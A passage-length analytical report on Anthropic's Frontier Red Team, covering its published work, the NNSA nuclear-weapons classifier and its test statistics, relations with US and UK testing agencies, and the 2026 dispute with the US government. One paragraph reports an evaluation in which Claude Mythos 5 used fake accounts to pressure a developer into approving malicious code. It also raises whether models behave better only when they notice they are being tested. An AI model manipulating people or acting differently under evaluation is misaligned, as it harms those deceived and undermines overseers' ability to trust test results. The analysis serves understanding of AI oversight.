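| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

Ten of the 15 posts are about cybersecurity, and only three are mainly for people who make or debate policy. The count by reader is less certain than the count by topic. For example, the post on hacking contests is counted as being for general readers, but it could have been counted as being for specialists. In the blog's introduction, Anthropic says it hopes to be useful to policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers. It doesn't mention computer security professionals, who could make the most use of many of the posts. Policymakers may still learn of a technical result from the press, as readers of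 Fortune did in February.

The blog is also a poor guide to how much testing the team does in each field, because a company can describe a software flaw once someone has repaired it, but a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens stays dangerous. The one biology post, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), explains why the company tests for the risk.

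The pattern seems to have continued on the company's main website. In November 2026, the team's page there gave a total of 38 articles and displayed five, all about software security or cryptography. One was a warning about GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities that its developer had released without meaningful safeguards.

### The objection about present-day harms

Many critics of AI companies would choose different subjects. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers distracts from harm that AI companies already do. Their examples included worker exploitation, the taking of other people's data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They were responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, but their argument also applies to a team that anticipates and publicizes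 possible catastrophes. Such a team may draw scarce specialists and senators' attention away from other problems.

Anthropic could reply that other teams cover many of these problems. Economic Research covers job losses, and Safeguards covers fraud. Societal Impacts covers the effects of everyday use, and the Institute's agenda includes the question of whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. A red team of about 15 people can't study everything, and some of the harms it works on would be too severe for society to learn from after they happen.

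This is a good answer for fraud and lost jobs, but the agenda has no questions about discrimination by AI systems, the use of copyrighted work in training, the treatment of people who label data, or AI's energy use. Public Policy works on household energy bills, but as an advocate. Several of the missing subjects concern Anthropic's own conduct, which a company has less reason to investigate, more than what outsiders might do with its model.

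The red team's work has also become less clearly separate from work on present-day harms. The Emerging Risks job was to cover subjects such as privacy, power and social relationships, with less attention to sudden catastrophes. The tests on tracking protesters followed real cases of surveillance. These subjects are closer to what the critics asked for, although the team still emphasizes misuse by outsiders.

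### How much the placement explains

The RSP and the staff's expertise probably explain most of the pattern. The tests for biology, hacking and autonomy would have been necessary whoever managed the team, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind run similar tests from other parts of their companies. The RSP isn't a complete explanation, because Anthropic was studying biological weapons before the policy existed and may have written its rules around dangers it already had in mind. But that early choice isn't evidence of the policy organization's influence either, since the team may not have been part of it yet.

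The large number of cybersecurity posts also has simpler explanations than the team reporting to policy, and they would apply equally to a team under technical leaders. A computer can check whether an attack worked, models have improved quickly at writing code, and the team employs people who know the field. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to publish about hacking, because it sells Claude Code Security, which finds flaws in customers' software. The company says the product builds on more than a year of research into Claude's hacking abilities, including the red team's.

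The team's place in the policy organization may have mattered more for the shop and the robot dog. Both date from its time there, and a head of policy is more likely than a head of research to reward such demonstrations. Graham and his researchers might have wanted to run them anyway.

The agenda's questions about insurance, the pricing of risk and crisis hotlines are the strongest sign of influence from above, because a group of machine-learning engineers would be unlikely to choose them on its own. None of the five posts on the red team's page in November was about these topics. If the team starts to publish answers to these questions, its place in the policy organization will have changed what it studies.

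## The nuclear partnership with the NNSA

Anthropic needed more outside help with its nuclear tests than with any others, because secrecy law makes it almost impossible for a private company to write and grade such tests alone. The NNSA, the US Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, began testing Claude in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency to build a classifier that identifies worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

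### Why Anthropic couldn't run the tests alone

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule applies even to people who have never seen a classified document.

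*AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton physics undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. A language model also learns mostly from public text, and it might combine that information into a weapon design as Phillips did. Nobody has settled how the law applies to a model's answers, but a company that went looking for dangerous ones would be taking a legal risk.

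Checking Claude's answers is just as hard. Suppose Anthropic's engineers asked Claude to solve a weapon design problem and got three different answers. They wouldn't know which, if any, was right. A government physicist might know but couldn't tell them, because that would confirm a secret to people without clearance. And if one of the answers was right, the engineers might have classified information on an ordinary company server.

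Anthropic had less trouble with this in its 2023 biology project. Outside experts could write questions about pathogens and discuss the answers with the company's staff because much of the relevant research is openly published.

### A year of testing in secret

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the NNSA started its nuclear tests with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) in a top secret environment. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. In a classified environment, cleared staff can ask questions that contain secrets and judge the answers without the questions or answers reaching Anthropic's ordinary systems.

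The tests became public in November 2024, seven months after they began. By then the NNSA was also testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anything the agency found that long after the release could improve the safeguards but couldn't affect the decision to launch.

The partnership seems to have been voluntary on both sides. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum that called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, but the NNSA had already been doing so for six months. Wendin Smith, a senior official at the agency, told Axios that national security required testing whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. That concern extends beyond the design of nuclear bombs to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without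 a nuclear explosion.

Anthropic didn't disclose what the NNSA found. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

After about a year, the agency began to help Anthropic reduce the risk as well as measure it. NNSA staff used what they had learned to draw up a list of indicators that distinguish potentially concerning conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to build defences from it.

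A list like this avoids the marking problem because it can describe conversations instead of correct answers. Anthropic hasn't published the indicators, but one could be a user asking how to obtain weapons material without inspectors noticing, which anyone can recognize as worrying without knowing secret information. However, Anthropic could learn to spot dangerous questions and still not know how well Claude would have answered them, unless the NNSA told the company more in private.

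### The classifier and its test scores

Anthropic turned the list into a real-time classifier, much like an email spam filter. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of new ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

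Invented prompts suited both the NNSA, which had to protect classified information, and Anthropic, which had to protect its users' data. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 of these synthetic prompts, and an Anthropic spokesperson cited privacy as the reason for not using real conversations.

The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, missing 5.2 percent, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly, which is the source of the "96% accuracy" in Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally gave the 5.2 percent as the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flagged, and later carried a correction. The difference matters because a missed conversation may help someone build a weapon,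 while a false alarm may put an innocent student under suspicion.

Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. If ten in every million conversations were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999 percent accurate.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of prompts of each kind, but we can estimate them from the percentages. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed concerning prompt. Errors were 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the concerning ones, so about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were concerning. The real numbers are probably close to 231 concerning prompts, 12 of them missed, and 85 harmless ones. Those numbers would produce all three published figures, and the total of 316 prompts fits FedScoop's "more than 300".

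Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If false alarms occur at a rate p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing none in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a rough upper limit on p. With 85 prompts, the limit is about 3.5 percent.

Even a much lower rate could be a serious problem, because dangerous conversations are so rare. The table compares the estimated test with an invented case in which ten of a million conversations are concerning, and the classifier detects 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

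| | Concerning, flagged | Concerning, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test, estimated | 219 | 12 | 0 | 85 |
| A million conversations, invented | about 10 | 0 or 1 | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

In the invented case, only about one alert in a thousand is real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. To show a rate that low by the 3/n rule, Anthropic would need to test about 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

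This calculation probably overstates the number of false alarms, because it treats all harmless conversations alike. The harmless prompts in the test were about nuclear subjects, such as nuclear medicine and education, and are much harder to classify than a request for a recipe. Suppose only 1,000 of the million conversations concern nuclear matters, and the classifier never flags the others. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would then produce about ten false alarms alongside the ten real ones, which a small team could easily check. Anthropic hasn't published the false-alarm rate across Claude's ordinary traffic, which is needed to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

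The detection rate may not hold for real users, because Anthropic generated the test prompts from the NNSA's examples. People with bad intentions may write quite differently, especially if they are trying to pass as students. Chance adds only about three percentage points of uncertainty either way, given about 231 concerning prompts. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds of testing, so the final scores are probably somewhat too high if they came from prompts it had already used for refinement. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, but didn't say whether they were the same prompts.

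### Early use on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was already using it to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Anthropic didn't give the percentage, which matters as much as the detection rate. Even a perfect classifier that checked one in ten conversations at random would catch only about one in ten of the concerning ones.

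Anthropic said that the classifier performed well but that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the invented ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, for example, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed those events.

Anthropic found these mistakes with a second tool, called hierarchical summarization. The tool reviews many flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that people were discussing the news. A second check like this can make a noisy classifier usable. If it correctly cleared 99 percent of the 10,000 false alarms in the invented case, people would have only 100 left to read. It would also have to avoid clearing the ten real alarms, and Anthropic gave no figures on how often the tool wrongly clears real ones.

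There is less evidence that the classifier catches people who mean harm. Anthropic said the classifier had caught concerning content, but its only example involved its own red teamers, who were entering deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test of whether the classifier worked outside the laboratory, but the testers weren't trying to evade it, as a spy or terrorist would.

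Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate for real traffic either, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many concerning conversations the classifier missed. The rate for single conversations may understate the chance of catching a determined person, since someone working on a weapon would probably need many conversations. If each had a 5.2 percent chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others, two in a row would get past it about 0.3 percent of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a person who finds a disguise that works can use it again.

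### Who did the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's full account of the classifier, published on the Frontier Red Team's blog, credits the company's "Policy and Safeguards teams" with building it. In a shorter announcement on its main website, Anthropic described the blog as the home of research by the Frontier Red Team "and occasionally other teams", so the post's appearance there doesn't establish who did the work.

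"Policy" could have included the red team, which was then part of the policy organization, but it more likely meant the staff who dealt with national security agencies. When the partnership became public in 2024, Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, spoke for the company. She told Axios that the federal government had expertise that AI companies needed to evaluate certain national security risks. Safeguards was the natural team to build and run a classifier.

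The blind test is another small clue to the Frontier Red Team's role. The red teamers in that test didn't know that the classifier might be running, but members of the Frontier Red Team probably would have known if the team had helped build it. The red teamers were therefore probably from Safeguards, or the Frontier Red Team had little to do with the project. The team's part in the nuclear work is undocumented. It may have advised on how to test models or helped edit the post, but there is no good evidence that it designed the NNSA's tests, saw the detailed results or built the classifier.

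The nuclear partnership is the best example of Anthropic's access to government specialists, but Favaro's staff and a team that reported to technical leaders seem to have been the ones who used that access, so it is weak evidence for keeping the red team in policy. It is better evidence that policy staff can be useful partners in a technical project, particularly when the hardest part is deciding what each side may tell the other. Anthropic said that resolving this was harder than the technical work.

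### Objections to the project

Phillips's student design suggests one reason to doubt that the classifier is important. If an undergraduate could design a bomb on paper in 1976, the knowledge was already within reach, and the main obstacle to building one is getting enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply. A government with its own weapons scientists could get the material, but it has less need of Claude and could use a model that Anthropic doesn't monitor.

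The NNSA presumably understood all this and still thought the tests were worth a year of its staff's time. Models might help with steps other than the basic design, and with radiological weapons, which need far less exotic material. A single success would also do so much harm that a cheap safeguard could be worthwhile even if it was very unlikely to be needed. These are reasonable grounds for building the classifier, but Anthropic would have had much the same grounds if the NNSA had found almost nothing. The classifier's existence therefore isn't evidence of what the agency found.

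A different objection concerns who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the first risk analyses of nuclear systems, done during the Cold War, set the limits society still uses to judge dangerous technologies. They point out that governments have agreed on no such limits for AI, and they want democratic deliberation about how much harm people should have to accept. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization often critical of AI companies.

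Their argument also applies to the classifier, which Anthropic announced some months later. Someone had to decide which conversations count as concerning, how many of them the classifier may miss, and how many innocent people's conversations the company may review to find one guilty person. The NNSA answers to Congress and the president, so the first decision had some public authority behind it. Anthropic seems to have made the other two itself. Publishing the indicators would help people evade the classifier, but Anthropic could publish the classifier's false-alarm rate on real traffic, or the number of conversations the company reviews, at little risk.

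Anthropic defends the balance it struck by arguing that an overly cautious system might refuse to help with legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, while an overly permissive one could help someone dangerous. The company took the absence of false positives in its test as a sign that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test included only about 85 harmless prompts, too few to justify this confidence, and the classifier soon raised false alarms over the Middle East.

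The project also covers only one way AI could affect nuclear safety. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects to using generative AI to speed up the licensing of nuclear facilities, and to efforts to loosen safety rules so that companies can build reactors faster. Anthropic's classifier is designed to detect people trying to build bombs, so it wouldn't stop an engineer from relying on a chatbot's mistaken safety analysis. The same report describes nuclear "safeguards" as meant to deter the spread of weapons by detecting misuse of nuclear material or technology early. The classifier has a similar purpose, but it detects suspicious words and can't tell whether the user has any nuclear material.

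Anthropic also had a commercial interest in working with the agency. The week before it announced the tests in 2024, it partnered with Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Six days after it announced the classifier, it introduced its advisory council of former senators and officials. According to Anthropic (2025), the council would help it find national security uses for its models and deepen its public-private partnerships. A company that wants to sell to security agencies benefits from being known as one they trust. That doesn't make the test results wrong, but it is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's account of how well the partnership went.

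### Whose question the tests answered

The NNSA wanted to know whether people could use Claude to get dangerous nuclear information, and it is the only party certain to have seen the full results. Its staff chose what to ask, judged the replies, and decided how much they could tell Anthropic. Outsiders don't know which subjects Claude knew well, where it made mistakes, or whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more dangerous than Claude 3 Sonnet, but the NNSA's staff presumably learned all of this.

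Anthropic wanted to recognise dangerous conversations without disrupting other users, and the list of indicators gave it a way to start. People outside both organizations would probably ask how much a model like Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Two years of work did not produce even a rough public answer, such as "less than a textbook" or "as much as a trained specialist". In biology, by contrast, Anthropic publishes scores and experts' ratings.

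Nuclear risks have since become less prominent in Anthropic's publications. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety, still listed nuclear risks along with chemical and biological ones (Anthropic, 2025). Its February 2026 risk report covered four categories of catastrophic risk, two on chemical and biological weapons and two on what AI systems might do with little human control. Anthropic said the report covered only its highest-priority threats and that it considered others important too. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical, biological and cyber tests but none on nuclear ones.

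This doesn't show that the NNSA stopped testing, since it never published its results. Anthropic may think that biological weapons are the greater danger because the materials are easier to get. Politics may also have interfered. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was by then reviewing all its uses of the company's technology.

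Anthropic wanted other AI developers to adopt the method, and its spokesperson told FedScoop they could easily do so. The company said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The Forum now has a group working on nuclear risks. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards, and will publish material only after experts have carefully reviewed it.

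The page lists no company that has adopted the classifier, and its only news item is the Axios report about Anthropic's announcement. Other developers may have built something similar without announcing it, perhaps with the NNSA's help. Even if every member of the Forum had adopted the method, it would protect only models that companies run on their own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without a classifier.

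## Work with other agencies, and the 2026 dispute with the US government

The NNSA's work with Anthropic was mainly testing Claude. Other government bodies do research with Claude, buy it, or restrict who else may use it. Different people at Anthropic handle these relationships, and the Frontier Red Team has a documented role in only some of them.

| Agency's part | Main examples | Anthropic staff involved |
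|---|---|---|
| Tester | CAISI, UK AISI, NNSA | Policy staff as go-between, with the Frontier Red Team, Alignment and Safeguards |
| Research partner | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Frontier Red Team, which published the work |
| Customer | Defence, intelligence and civilian agencies | Probably sales staff, with the chief executive and head of policy in the 2026 talks |
| Regulator | Commerce Department, White House | Senior executives; otherwise unclear |

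The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026, the same department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models.

### CAISI, UK AISI and the person who connects them

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test advanced models for their governments, and companies give them access voluntarily.

The British institute builds some of its own tests and, unlike the NNSA, publishes scores. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute ran a newer version of Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The model completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere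 from about 7 to 65 percent.

The institute also studies how models behave. During one of its evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models noticed they were being tested. An outside tester is valuable partly because it can publicly dispute the company's explanation. At Anthropic, studying model behavior falls to the Alignment team more than to the Frontier Red Team.

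Anthropic sought a main day-to-day contact for CAISI and UK AISI in a job ad titled *Technical Policy Lead, Government & Third-Party Safety Partnerships*, which had a deadline of January 5, 2026. The new hire would manage joint tests before and after a model's release, control the testers' access to models, and help the lawyers negotiate agreements. They would also decide which requests from outside safety organizations deserved the staff's time.

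Anthropic described the job, which was in the International Policy team, as a bridge between the government institutes and its own Policy, Frontier Red Team, Alignment, Safeguards and Legal teams. By that description, a British tester with a question for the red team would go through a policy employee, though engineers on both sides may still talk directly once a project is under way.

The arrangement saves four or five teams from each negotiating with the same small institutes, but it also creates a possible conflict of interest. In the ad, Anthropic sought someone who would help outsiders evaluate its models independently and also support its policy objectives, such as similar safety standards across countries. The person who rations access could favour testers whose work helps with those objectives. Anthropic did try to hire someone who would know the testers' side well, and suggested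 experience at CAISI, UK AISI or a similar organization.

When Anthropic placed the ad, this role and the red team were probably both in Jack Clark's organization. In the March reorganization, International Policy most likely moved to Sarah Heck with the rest of the advocacy work. If so, the role now connects two separate units.

### The simulated water plant

The red team's clearest example of research with a government partner is its project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an Energy Department laboratory. PNNL runs the simulated water treatment plant for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks.

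The researchers were working on adversary emulation, in which defenders copy a particular attacker's methods to see which steps their systems fail to detect. The defenders then fix the gaps and repeat the attack to check that the fixes work. Specialists normally need a long time to reconstruct an attack, which limits how often defenders can do this.

PNNL's researchers wrote software that gave Claude ready-made tools for common actions on a network. They could then describe an attack in ordinary English, and Claude would break it into steps and carry them out. In one run, a tool for bypassing User Account Control, a Windows security feature, failed. Claude recognized the failure and switched to another known method that the researchers hadn't built into the tool.

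PNNL estimated that Claude cut the time to reconstruct an attack from multiple weeks to three hours. If "multiple weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks, the work went at least about 27 times faster. But Anthropic doesn't describe a human team doing the same task for comparison, and the three hours seem to exclude the time researchers spent writing the software. PNNL's estimate is for Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

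Two PNNL researchers led the project and shared their data with Anthropic for the post. Anthropic argued that neither side could have done the experiment alone, because Anthropic had the model and the laboratory had a realistic plant. That is true, but the laboratory could have done much of this work as an ordinary Claude customer. The red team brought the results to a wider audience, though it's less clear how much it contributed to the experiment.

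### Government customers

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, has used a special version called Claude Gov on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed civilian agencies that were using or trying Claude, including the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management.

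There is little sign of the Frontier Red Team in these relationships, and even Safeguards has a limited role. A monitor in Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company therefore can't watch for misuse by these customers the way it does on its ordinary traffic, for example with the nuclear classifier.

Government customers may also see a safeguard as a defect. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency so its staff could use the model.

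### The break with the Department of War

The 2026 dispute began as a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025, the department was planning to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

From December to early March, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Amodei based his case partly on Claude's behavior, saying that it couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Claims like these depend on testing, but it isn't clear which of Anthropic's teams supplied the evidence.

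Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

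Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on March 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days of March 6, or by September 2.

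Hegseth had also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the official letter covered only the use of Claude in work for the department. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, no other AI company, Chinese companies included, had faced an equivalent sanction.

Anthropic sued on March 9. The defendants in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include the departments behind Anthropic's nuclear tests and the water plant project: the Energy Department, parent of both the NNSA and PNNL, and the Department of Homeland Security, parent of CISA.

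The company has since won one case and lost another. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. The government had argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but backed away from that claim once it was clear that the company had no such access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge concluded that the government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

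On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way, two to one, in a separate case under a different procurement law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain national security functions. A company could do this before delivery, so its lack of access afterwards doesn't resolve that concern.

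Dangerous-capability tests wouldn't remove it either. They can show that a model can do a task, but they can't easily rule out that it will refuse or fail in a situation nobody thought to test. This is true of every company's models, so the disagreement is largely about whether Anthropic's conduct gave the department a special reason to distrust it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

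### Engineers at the NSA

Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest models despite the ban. In June 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive hacking and had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The NSA is part of the department that had declared the company a risk.

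Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls them "forward deployed engineers", an industry term for engineers who work on a customer's premises, so they probably came from Anthropic's commercial side. The Frontier Red Team knows a great deal about Mythos's hacking abilities and could have lent people or advice, but there is no evidence that it did. There is also no good public evidence of whether the engineers are still there.

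Other agencies also used Mythos. A US official said it had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorized test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). By July, CISA was reportedly using it to search government code for weaknesses (The News International, 2026, *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government*).

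### The June order on foreign access

On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so any who worked on the red team would have lost access to the models they were supposed to test.

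The order was an unprecedented use of export control law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), because it restricted the mere use of a model. Within two weeks Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. In a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, quoted by Fortune (2026), he credited the company with working with the government on the risks.

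The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the limits. The conditions gave the government a continuing say in how Anthropic handles its most capable models.

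### What happened to the tests

It is unclear whether the NNSA's testing has continued. It may have ended with the Energy Department review that Salem reported in March. Testing a model requires using it, so a strict reading of the president's order would have ended the nuclear tests too, though officials could have made an exception for them. The water plant experiment ended before the dispute began, and it is also unclear whether PNNL has done any follow-up work with Claude.

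American testing of new models continued in some form. In September, Anthropic let US organizations similar to UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). These organizations presumably included CAISI, although Kelly doesn't name it.

By July, the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In August, it finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the document, the measures testers would use, or a starting date. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release a model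 may not feel free to decline the testing.

British testing continued through the spring without visible disruption. UK AISI published its cyber range results in May, two months after Anthropic sued the US government. The June order would have barred the institute's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for 18 days. A longer interruption began on September 1, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

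Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. An official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Since UK AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, either the policy was newer than the official implied or it had previously left time for both countries to test before release.

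The institute could presumably still test Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards and went on general release that day. But those safeguards block many hacking requests, so the scores would have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic did have outside checks on other risks. For example, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested how far the model could speed up AI research.

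On October 11 a British newspaper reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). About six weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, developers could again give models to the institute before release.

### Whether the link to policy mattered

None of these conflicts seems to have started with the Frontier Red Team or its place in the company. The department objected to contract terms and Anthropic's public criticism, Commerce was worried about weak safeguards, and the White House wanted to see new models before the British did.

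OpenAI is a rough comparison because in 2025 its testers worked closer to security and research. It received the same request about UK AISI, and the government also asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In those cases, keeping testers away from policy did not obviously protect OpenAI. The government designated only Anthropic a supply chain risk, while OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. The companies' positions on contract terms and Anthropic's public criticism explain that difference better than their testers' place in each organization.

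A link to policy could still leave testing more exposed to political disputes, because the same people may handle both the disputes and the contacts with testers. Heck was in the room when Hegseth made his threats, and her department now probably includes the person who deals with CAISI. An official angry with the company might stop answering messages about tests. There is no evidence that this happened. Moving the red team to research wouldn't have prevented it, because the main contact for government testers would still have been in policy.

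The opposite view, that policy contacts kept testing going, is also plausible, but the government's demand for Mythos is a simpler explanation. The NSA and CISA were reportedly using the model while Anthropic was suing the government, and agencies that depend on a model have good reason to keep testing it. Existing contacts must have made it easier for Anthropic and the Commerce Department to settle their dispute in 18 days. But the red team doesn't appear in any public account of the settlement, and Lutnick's letter went to an executive in charge of computing.

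Anthropic moved the red team into the Institute in the same month as the formal designation. It gave reasons other than the crisis for the move, and had probably been preparing a change of that size before the talks collapsed, although separating testers from lobbyists would have been a sensible response to the crisis. Because the team changed units just as relations broke down, these events do not show whether its tests would have suffered more or less if it had stayed in the policy organization.

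## How test results reach release decisions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The officer is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Frontier Red Team can give the two of them evidence and argue for a delay, but it has no vote under the policy.

### The route through the company

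Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the most serious threats, the test results and the safeguards, and explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the remaining risk.

Suppose a trial finds that novices get much further towards a biological weapon with a new model's help than without it. Anthropic's specialists write up the result and assess how much danger remains with safeguards in place. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The draft and the comments go to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to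 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

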